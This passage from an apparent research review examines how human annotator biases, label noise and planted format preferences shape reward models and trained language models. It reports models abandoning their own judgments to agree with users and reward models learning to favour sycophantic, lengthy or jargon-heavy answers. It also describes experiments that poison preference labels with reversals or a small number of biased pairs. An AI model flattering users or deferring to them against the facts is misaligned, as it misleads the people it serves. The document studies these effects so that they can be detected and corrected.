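Developers already use simpler filters. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected labels from three to five annotators for most comparisons, on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. They kept the three most similar labels for each comparison and discarded the 10% of comparisons where even these were far apart. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

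Some of that rise is automatic, since dropping the labels that differ most must increase agreement. The remaining labels may not be more accurate. If three annotators choose a vivid but wrong answer and a fourth chooses the right one, this procedure deletes the correct label.

### Order of presentation

In the same dataset, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest either that stronger models wrote more of the second answers or that annotators favour what they read last. Either explanation could also account for the scores for the individual answers, which were higher for the second answer in 39.3% of comparisons and for the first in 33.9%.

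Swapping the order is a better test, because the answers stay the same. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, showed a tenth of its comparisons again with the two options reversed. On average, people's verdicts stayed the same more than 90% of the time. The order can therefore account for at most about one changed verdict in ten, and some of those changes would have happened anyway. Developers can also randomise the order, which turns any remaining effect into random error. (An experiment described in the next section instead swapped people's choices after they had made them.)

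### Scores that contradict choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared two ways of scoring the same answers from 1 to 7. Some annotators saw each answer on its own, and others scored two answers side by side. In 58% of 500 comparisons, the two methods gave different results for which answer was better. Some of these differences may be small, such as a tie under one method and a one-point lead under the other. The researchers think that annotators notice different qualities when they can compare answers.

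Wang and colleagues found a much closer match between scores and preferences. Their annotators scored both answers and then chose between them, and the difference in scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. But the annotators made both judgments in one sitting with both answers in view, and the researchers had averaged the most similar labels. When two answers had equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A choice can thus reveal a difference too small to show up in a five-point score.

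People also use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) studied expert judgments of aesthetic quality. One annotator's average score was 2.30 out of 5, and another's was 3.65. The share of scores that an annotator placed at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs, which avoids differences in how they use the scale. But this agreement doesn't show that people would still make those choices on reflection.

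### Confident tone

The best evidence of a specific bias concerns tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority, and hid these instructions from the annotators. They also varied how complex the language was. They collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers, with separate groups of people scoring overall quality and marking errors. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

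Annotators missed factual errors in general, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language did not noticeably change how many errors annotators reported, although the researchers found fewer errors in complex answers.

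Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality score (0.68), but this is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may sound more assertive.

An earlier part of the study suggests how such errors end up in preference labels. When annotators saw an answer to a different prompt, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, despite instructions to judge factual accuracy independently of the prompt. Their poor overall impression had affected a specific judgment. Factual errors also lowered the overall quality score much less than refusals did. An annotator who chooses by overall impression could therefore prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious correct answer.

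The models in that study are old, and the annotators rated answers rather than choosing between them. A more recent experiment, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), added hedged wording to an AI partner's statements in a joint task. When only the wrong statements were hedged, people accepted 34% of them, compared with 59% without hedges, and rated them on average 17 points out of 100 less likely to be correct. They accepted correct statements about as often as before.

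In another version, the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct statements. People rated the correctness of such hedged statements at 59 on average, compared with 82 without the hedge. In this small number of cases, hedging made people doubt true statements.

Trusting a hedged statement less is sensible if hedges usually mark mistakes. It becomes a bias when tone is a poor guide to accuracy, and a language model can sound confident about anything. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people advising quiz-takers hedged about 40% more often than language models did, and suggests that the models' confident style won them trust. The human and machine advice could differ in other ways, so tone is only a plausible explanation for the models' success. The paper adds that confidence may backfire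 when quiz-takers already know the advice is wrong, so annotators' own knowledge should limit the effect.

### Length, agreement and other traits

A correlation between answer length and ratings cannot establish that annotators are biased towards long answers, because longer answers may contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) made a more direct comparison, using pairs of answers to the same question that differed in one feature. It recruited 300 participants per study and sampled 100 pairs each for length, structure, jargon and sycophancy, and it also examined vagueness. A flaw in a reward model does not prove that annotators share it. In one example, most people chose an answer with specific technical details, while the reward models scored an answer that listed broad topics higher.

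Annotators' preferences also vary between datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how closely people's choices matched traits of the answers, again using Cohen's kappa. Kappa is positive when people tended to choose the answer with more of a trait, and negative when they tended to reject it. The table compares two human preference datasets, MultiPref and PRISM, with votes from a public website where visitors compare models.

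| Trait | MultiPref | Public website | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user even if factually incorrect | −0.36 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.18 | −0.75 | −0.33 |
| Is more polite | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Uses more bold and italic text | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Visitors to the website, who vote on answers to their own prompts, tended to choose answers that agreed with a mistaken user, while MultiPref annotators tended to reject such answers when judging responses to other people's prompts. This fits the conjecture from Shapira and colleagues, described in the previous section, that people reward agreement more when they label answers to their own prompts. But PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, and they were close to neutral. The datasets also differ in their instructions, topics and models, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference. It does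 make it unlikely that everyone shares the same taste for being agreed with.

### Biases presumed from general psychology

Most of the evidence on other biases comes from tasks other than labelling AI answers. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first number or suggestion, might affect annotators who see a proposed score before giving their own, but the nearest experiment concerns a different task. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students labelled posts with a suggested label already in view. They corrected 101 wrong suggestions that a post supported a measure and 88 wrong suggestions that it was only a comment, but these counts don't show how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

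Hosking and colleagues also report a priming effect, in which earlier material influenced their annotators' later judgments. Priming is related to anchoring, but finding it does not establish anchoring. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety draws on general psychology to list several other biases that could affect human raters. Such lists help researchers decide what to test, but they do not establish whether a bias appears when people compare two AI answers, or how large it is. For example, swapping the order of answers had little effect in *PARIKSHA*, although order effects are well known in psychology.

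The hypothesis from the previous section that strain changes what annotators prefer is also untested. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base it on reports of distress among content moderators, who work with violent and abusive material. Direct evidence about people who compare AI answers is scarce. The researchers describe two ways strain could affect preference labels. Workers might carry it over from moderation tasks, in which case their choices should depend on their earlier assignments. Or they might encounter distressing prompts while comparing answers, in which case their choices should drift within a session as such prompts accumulate.

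They make five predictions. The most direct is that the longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer answers that validate the user unconditionally. Only companies with records of individual annotators can test this. The other four concern the behaviour of trained models. One is that immediate comfort and validation should be most common in answers to people in distress and least common in answers to neutral questions. Evidence that annotators' choices stay stable over time, after accounting for changes in topic, model and guidelines, would weaken the hypothesis.

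Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would collect 3,000 answers, five to each of 200 prompts from three successive versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open language model. It would test only whether their measures of emotional style are reliable and can distinguish between types of prompt and stages of training. GPT-4o, not human annotators, judged the new comparisons for this model's preference training, so even a clear result could not show that strained annotators caused the model's emotional style. They also propose a controlled experiment that could show this by comparing the choices of people under induced stress with those of people in neutral conditions. They note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

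## Experiments and audits on reward models

A study of annotators can find a bias in the labels, but it can't show that a reward model learns it. To test that, researchers can alter the labels, train new reward models on them and compare the scores. They can also audit finished reward models by checking which answers score highly. Audits cover reward models that developers use, but only experiments can show that a change in the labels caused a change in the scores.

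### Secretly swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports three experiments. The first, on people, borrows a method from psychology in which participants choose between two faces and the experimenter then secretly swaps in the face they rejected. In the original study, participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps, an effect called choice blindness.

Wu asked 50 online workers to each choose between the answers in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants their selected answer on a new page and asked them to explain the choice in writing. Four times per participant, Wu instead showed the other answer, labeled as the participant's choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

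One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Wu sorted the participants' written reasons and found that such clear cases were a minority.

| What the participant wrote about | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
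| The answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 71 | 35.5% |

In the second row, participants may have written from memory without rereading the page. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that a developer needn't care why people stay silent, because the label is wrong either way, but in ordinary labelling nobody swaps an annotator's choice after it is made.

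Missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was biased or even unstable, because a person can choose the better answer for a good reason and forget its wording a moment later. More worrying, participants agreed with the dataset's labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original annotators about 63% of the time.

In the second experiment, Wu tested whether fifteen language models would do better as judges. Each model compared 200 pairs, and a follow-up message then calmly thanked it for preferring the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could look back at their first reply, which gave reasons for the choice. When the first reply contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, including DeepSeek-R1,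 where it went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message stated the model's choice correctly but said the other answer was much better, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error invalidated the condition for two others. So a model that can report its own choice correctly may still abandon it to agree with the user.

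### Reversing labels at random

For the third experiment, Wu reversed a random share of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result, using DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu measured accuracy and margin on unaltered test pairs. The margin is the average reward of the chosen answers minus that of the rejected ones. It halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. Accuracy hardly changed at first. The table gives the results for DeBERTa.

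| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the unaltered model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A halved margin is less serious than it sounds because, as explained in the theory section, random errors shrink reward differences without changing which answer is ahead. If all differences shrink by the same factor, a developer can compensate with a higher τ.

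The changes in ranking are more serious, but they mostly don't show up in accuracy because they nearly cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, about 6% of test pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes might have happened without the reversed labels, since reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points also disagree on some pairs.

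The reversed labels add to errors already in the data, which Wu estimates at 10–15% from the 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. That estimate looks low, because if both groups erred independently and equally often, 63% agreement would imply that about a quarter of each group's labels were wrong.

When half of the labels are reversed, they carry no information about which answer is better. DeBERTa still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Annotators' preferences can't have caused this, so a reward model can favour long answers without learning to do so from people.

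Wu also reversed 30% of the labels selectively. Reversing labels on the closest pairs, where the two rewards differed least, nearly eliminated the margin in both models, while reversing them on the clearest pairs preserved most of it. DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently after reversals on the closest pairs, 23% after reversals on the clearest pairs, and 20% after the same number of random reversals. Wu concludes that real errors do more harm than random ones, because people are most likely to err on close pairs.

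The evidence for this last step is weak. It comes from the language models, which accepted a false account of their choice more often when their preference was "weak". But Wu counted a preference as weak if it contradicted the human label, which is not the same as being unsure. Also, real indecision would produce a mix of right and wrong labels on close pairs, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

Finally, Wu used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the selected answers with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. Selecting with the unaltered model raised the score by 0.335, while selecting with the model trained with half the labels reversed left it unchanged. Because the scoring model comes from the same dataset, the test measures distance from the unaltered model, not from good human judgment.

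Each damaged model's scores kept rising with N, as any scores would, because the highest of 64 is never lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watched only the reward would wrongly infer steady progress. Wu shows that statistical tests can detect reversed labels even when only 10% are reversed, but the tests need several reward models or a clean one for comparison, and developers usually have neither.

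Reversing labels at random imitates annotators who choose inconsistently, so the experiment shows how much random error a reward model can tolerate. It doesn't test whether the model would learn a cognitive bias, because a bias would push labels towards answers with a particular feature, such as a confident tone.

### Implanting a taste for lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, biased preference labels in favour of particular formats. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed every answer that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs that differed only in that one answer used a list or bold text, and always labelled that answer as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 further pairs for each format, which again differed only in format.

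| Biased pairs added | List version scores higher | Bold version scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.7% | 77.5% | 88% |
| 1.4% | 79.5% | not tested alone |

The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. This is the clearest evidence that a reward model learns a consistent bias in its labels, even when very few labels have it.

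The experiment's conditions made the format preference easy to learn, though. The rest of the data contained no examples of the format, so nothing there contradicted the added labels. The two responses in each added pair differed only in format, so nothing else could explain the label. In real preference data, annotators don't always choose lists, and responses with lists often have better content.

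The percentages also show how often the list scores higher, not by how much. Because a reward model always gives the same text the same score, even a tiny bonus for lists would produce a figure of 100% if it applied to every answer.

People seem to prefer these formats, but less strongly than GPT-4 does. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models, 7.6% of the preferred answers used bold text, compared with 4.5% of the rejected ones. When GPT-4 judged answers for a benchmark, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The two sets of answers differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough.

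### Pairs that differ in one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* audits four public reward models on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and the original, so that both versions would show traces of machine editing. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge.

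On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied widely by feature. People and reward models both chose the structured version about 90% of the time, and they disagreed on only 13% of those pairs. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the rate was 47.5% for reward models and 20.9% for people. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. LLM judges, tested separately, chose it in 75–85% of pairs.

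Some of the disagreement comes from the human judges. The paper's agreement figures imply that all three judges agreed on only 14 of 89 length comparisons (16%) and 19 of 85 sycophancy comparisons (22%), after the researchers excluded ties and split votes. Three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time, although these judges could also call a tie. The majority vote is therefore an unreliable standard for those two features, and even a perfect reward model would often disagree with it.

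To see whether the biases came from the training data, the researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had trained. The structured answer was the preferred one in 65.5% of comparisons where only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon was the preferred one in 54.4% of comparisons where only one answer used jargon. The paper treats these labels as human choices, although the collection also includes comparisons that language models helped to produce.

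On the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices, but the difference in sign matters more, because on average people leaned slightly against these features while the reward models leaned towards them.

Reward models matched people closely on structure, but on length they went against most of the people who judged the same pairs, so they don't simply copy human biases.

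Such a departure could arise without any biased annotator, and jargon is a possible example. In ordinary data, technical terms often appear in answers by someone who knows the subject, and an annotator may choose those answers for their content. A reward model could learn to reward the terms themselves, and would then overrate answers where the jargon adds nothing, as in the rewritten pairs. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it fits both the slight lean towards jargon in the training labels and people's strong dislike of it in the rewritten pairs.

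### Repairing the reward model

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also tests a correction that changes the training data but not the assumed rationality of annotators. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer and the preference unchanged. They then trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For the structure and jargon features, they also included some ordinary comparisons.

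Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The change in disagreement differed greatly between features. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often the version with the feature scores higher | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
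| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. It may have got worse for structure and sycophancy, because the reward models already favoured these features no more than people did, and the repair reduced that preference further. A developer would therefore need to measure people's preferences before deciding which features to penalise.

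The researchers also corrected the biases toward length, jargon and vagueness together, using 500 rewritten pairs for each. The reward models then scored the longer version higher in 45.2% of pairs, down from 60.1% but still above the 33.7% in which humans preferred it. For jargon, the share fell to about 23%, close to the human rate of 20.9%. RewardBench performance dropped by about 0.9%.

Deleting the formatted examples works less well. In a separate test, *From Lists to Emojis* reports that removing every pair with bold text or lists discarded 57% of a dataset. The resulting reward model no longer favoured either format, but its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

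In the same paper, a reward model that gives each answer two scores worked better. Training pushes one score to track the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it, and the second can then serve as the reward. This cut the rate at which lists scored higher from 92.5% to 53%, and the rate for bold text from 89% to 50.5%, with little loss of accuracy. The method requires the developer to name each unwanted feature and count it automatically, which is easy for bold text but much harder for vivid but irrelevant detail.

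### Labels that a reward model does not follow

Reward models can also fail to learn what annotators chose. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) compared two public reward models of the same design, one trained on other datasets and one also trained on HH-RLHF. The first scored the human-preferred answer higher in 57% of HH-RLHF pairs and the second in 74%. Even after training on these labels, the second model contradicted 26% of them, including 8% where the first model had ranked the answers as the annotators did.

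Revel and colleagues then asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with that label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. They take this as a sign that many of the labels in the second group are ambiguous. If some of those labels are mistakes, it is better that the reward models didn't learn them. But language models can misread a pair in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove the annotators wrong.

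Training on HH-RLHF also changed which features raised the score. After accounting for the other features, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text in the first model and 2.09 points higher in the second. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, so the human labels seem to have weakened the reward model's existing bias toward eloquent writing. Tone still affected the scores, and rewriting answers to sound more positive made the second model's scores more likely to contradict the human choice.

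### Every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) audited ten public reward models. They prompted each model for the greatest thing ever in one word and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 per model. They repeated this for the best and the worst thing ever.

For the question about the best thing, the scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. For the question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal individually. Christian and colleagues compare this to a framing effect in people. If one holiday has both more attractions and more drawbacks than another, people tend to pick it both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel.

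The reward model's pattern only loosely resembles the human one. Choosing one holiday and cancelling the other are the same decision, so the human answers contradict each other. Asking for the best thing ever and asking for the worst are different questions with different right answers, and it isn't an error for a reward model to attend to different words for each. The study also didn't examine the training labels, so it can't show that the pattern came from annotators.

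The reward models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones. This effect was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of the effect. After adjustment for how positive each word is, it remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues compare the effect to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like what they have often seen. But they suspect it comes from the language models that developers build reward models from, which have learned which words are frequent.

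Reward model scores only partly matched human preferences. Christian and colleagues had reward models score thousands of items that visitors to a public website had ranked by pairwise votes. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between people and models, and 0.55 between pairs of models. Five models ranked "unconditional love" first, and one ranked "sports bra" first. Some difference between people and models is expected, because the website's visitors aren't a representative sample and they could see pictures.

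"Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but about 6,600th on average in the models', a difference that is harder to excuse. Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. As with jargon, the bias could come from sound individual choices. Annotators rightly reject hateful answers, but these often name a group, so the reward model may learn to penalise the name.

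### Familiar text

Human ratings also provide evidence of a preference for familiar text. Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to rate the more typical of two equally correct answers as more helpful (see the theory section). Their estimates are precise enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Besides familiarity and ease of reading, they also propose that examples that come easily to mind seem more likely, and that people examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe. These causes can't be distinguished using the ratings.

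A reward model could therefore acquire a preference for familiar text from the ratings or from the language model it is built on. Better training on the ratings would not remove a preference that comes from them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this preference, because people express it in their ratings. An experimenter could separate the two sources by training reward models from the same language model on ratings with and without this preference. The audits of finished models don't make this comparison.

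### Agreement with the user

The best-known claim about bias in preference data is that annotators reward agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used these features to predict the human choices and were right for 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

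With the other features held constant, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. The labels therefore modestly favoured agreement with the user, but they also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions and scored answers to them with the reward model used for Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. An answer that convincingly endorsed the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the reward model favors agreement, because the bare correction gave no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45%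 of the time.

Crowdworkers who compared the same kinds of answers also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up. Their errors are therefore better evidence that they lacked knowledge and were misled by persuasive writing than that they wanted to be agreed with.

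The 2023 analysis didn't separate justified from unjustified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) does so for three datasets of human choices: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects judgments from five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check, these grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

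| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset behind the 2023 result, much of the preference for agreement appears on claims where agreeing is right, and little appears on invalid moral claims. In Chatbot Arena, the preference is strongest where agreement does harm. This fits the earlier conjecture about people who label answers to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's visitors do. But the comparison doesn't control for other differences between the datasets or other qualities of the answers, such as length.

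Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model can come to reward agreement with users who are wrong, even if no annotator did so. If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will mostly choose answers that agree with them, and the model may learn to reward agreement itself.

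## Language models after training: which biases they show and where these come from

Trained language models show many of the biases psychologists have found in people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 models for 30 of these biases, with 1,000 tests per bias. Each test presents a management decision in two versions, and only one contains the element that sways people. In a test for anchoring, both versions have a marketing manager decide what share of a budget to spend on a social media campaign, but one begins with the question of whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer moved in the direction typical of people.

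The models' average score was 0.39 for anchoring, 0.41 for the framing effect (sensitivity to how a choice is worded) and 0.33 for loss aversion. Most of the 30 biases had positive scores. Two had strongly negative scores. One of these was status quo bias, where the models leaned towards change, while people tend to keep things as they are.

Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between how biased a model was and its size or general ability. But their overall measure ignores the direction of each score. A baseline that answered at random scored 0.54, higher than any real model (0.32 to 0.41), so the measure also reflects inconsistency. By contrast, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models experiments designed for people and found that larger and more advanced models answered more like humans in tasks about preferences.

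Other biases in models don't resemble human ones. People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for this tendency in models and instead found that they tended to answer "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing the options from A and B to "yes" and "no" raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

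Malberg and colleagues think human biases probably enter models through human-written text and RLHF. But they tested only finished models, so their tests can't determine which part of training produced a bias.

### Before and after tuning

Chat models first learn to predict text in pretraining, then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. Preference training follows, through RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO). Many recent models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks their answers, for instance to maths problems.

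Researchers can find which training stage adds a bias by testing the same model before and after each stage. They can also fine-tune several pretrained models on several datasets, in every combination, to see whether a bias depends on the pretrained model or the fine-tuning data. Only a comparison of a model before and after preference training gives direct evidence about preference labels.

An early comparison of this kind comes from Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*. They tested three biases:

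- **Certainty effect.** People tend to take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When the chances are 25% and 20%, they tend to go for the $4,000.
- **Belief bias.** People tend to accept an argument as logically valid when they find its conclusion believable.
- **Decoy effect.** Adding a clearly inferior third product can change which of the other two people choose.

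The table gives the scores for three versions of GPT-3. As before, a positive score means a bias in the human direction.

| Bias | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | With RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Decoy effect, cheaper product | −0.17 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
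| Decoy effect, more expensive product | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.02 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that RLHF can amplify biases. Their evidence is the change in scores from the third column to the fourth, but OpenAI has not disclosed everything that changed between those two versions. Instruction tuning without preference training also raised scores in other models. In Mistral 7B, for example, the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.29.

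The low scores of pretrained models are also hard to interpret. The pretrained GPT-3 nearly always chose the last product on the list, so a decoy could rarely change its choice. The researchers also took the tuned models' answers from generated text, but for pretrained models they compared the probabilities of a fixed set of answers. When they added examples of the question format to the prompt, the pretrained Mistral's certainty effect rose to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. Most other pretrained models' scores stayed low. Some of the apparent increase in bias after tuning may therefore reflect a greater ability to answer such questions at all.

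### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a crossed design, fine-tuning each of two pretrained models (OLMo-7B and T5-11B) on each of two instruction datasets (Tulu-2 and Flan). They repeated each combination three times with different random seeds, then measured 32 biases, 30 of them with Malberg and colleagues' tests.

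The original fine-tuning had moved the two models' belief bias on valid arguments in opposite directions, from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. After the swap, most versions of OLMo still had negative scores and most versions of T5 still had positive ones, so the direction depended on the pretrained model rather than the fine-tuning data.

To compare the models on all 32 biases at once, the researchers used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when members of a group resemble each other more than outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Pretraining clearly mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is still low, so the two pretraining groups overlapped a good deal. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

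OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between them before fine-tuning. The controlled experiment shows that instruction data has limited influence on a model's pattern of biases. More importantly for RLHF, the experiment had no preference stage, so it doesn't test the influence of preference labels.

This result is compatible with the one from 2023. Before fine-tuning, both models scored close to zero on belief bias. Fine-tuning brought the bias out, and the pretrained model determined its direction.

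### Moral advice

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) trace two biases to a later stage. They compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. One of the biases was omission bias, a preference for doing nothing even when acting would lead to a better outcome. People have it too, but the models endorsed inaction more often.

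Cheung and colleagues also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when a question was reworded without changing the action it was about. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between "yes" and "no" wordings, while the gap in four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find the source of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, Meta's chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the biases (PsyPost, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*).

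This points to chatbot training, but doesn't show which part of it caused the lean towards "no", because Meta used both example answers and preference comparisons. Annotators probably didn't pass it on directly, since people hardly show it themselves. They could still have caused it indirectly, as suggested earlier for jargon, if they preferred cautious replies and many of those began with "no".

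### Isolating preference training

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each training stage, so researchers can test the effect of preference training separately. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, did this with a coin flip. In the prompt, a user says that a coin will decide whether they request a harmless task or a harmful one, and the message stops just before the result. Heads and tails should be equally likely, but many chat models give a higher probability to the side that leads to the harmless task.

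In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias stayed flat through supervised fine-tuning and rose sharply during DPO. In a parallel model, OLMo 3 32B Think, it didn't appear at any stage. The Instruct model's preference data ranked chat answers, while the Think model's data contrasted the work of stronger and weaker models on reasoning problems. Nguyen suggests that the content of the preferences caused the bias, rather than DPO itself, although the two models may also differ in other ways.

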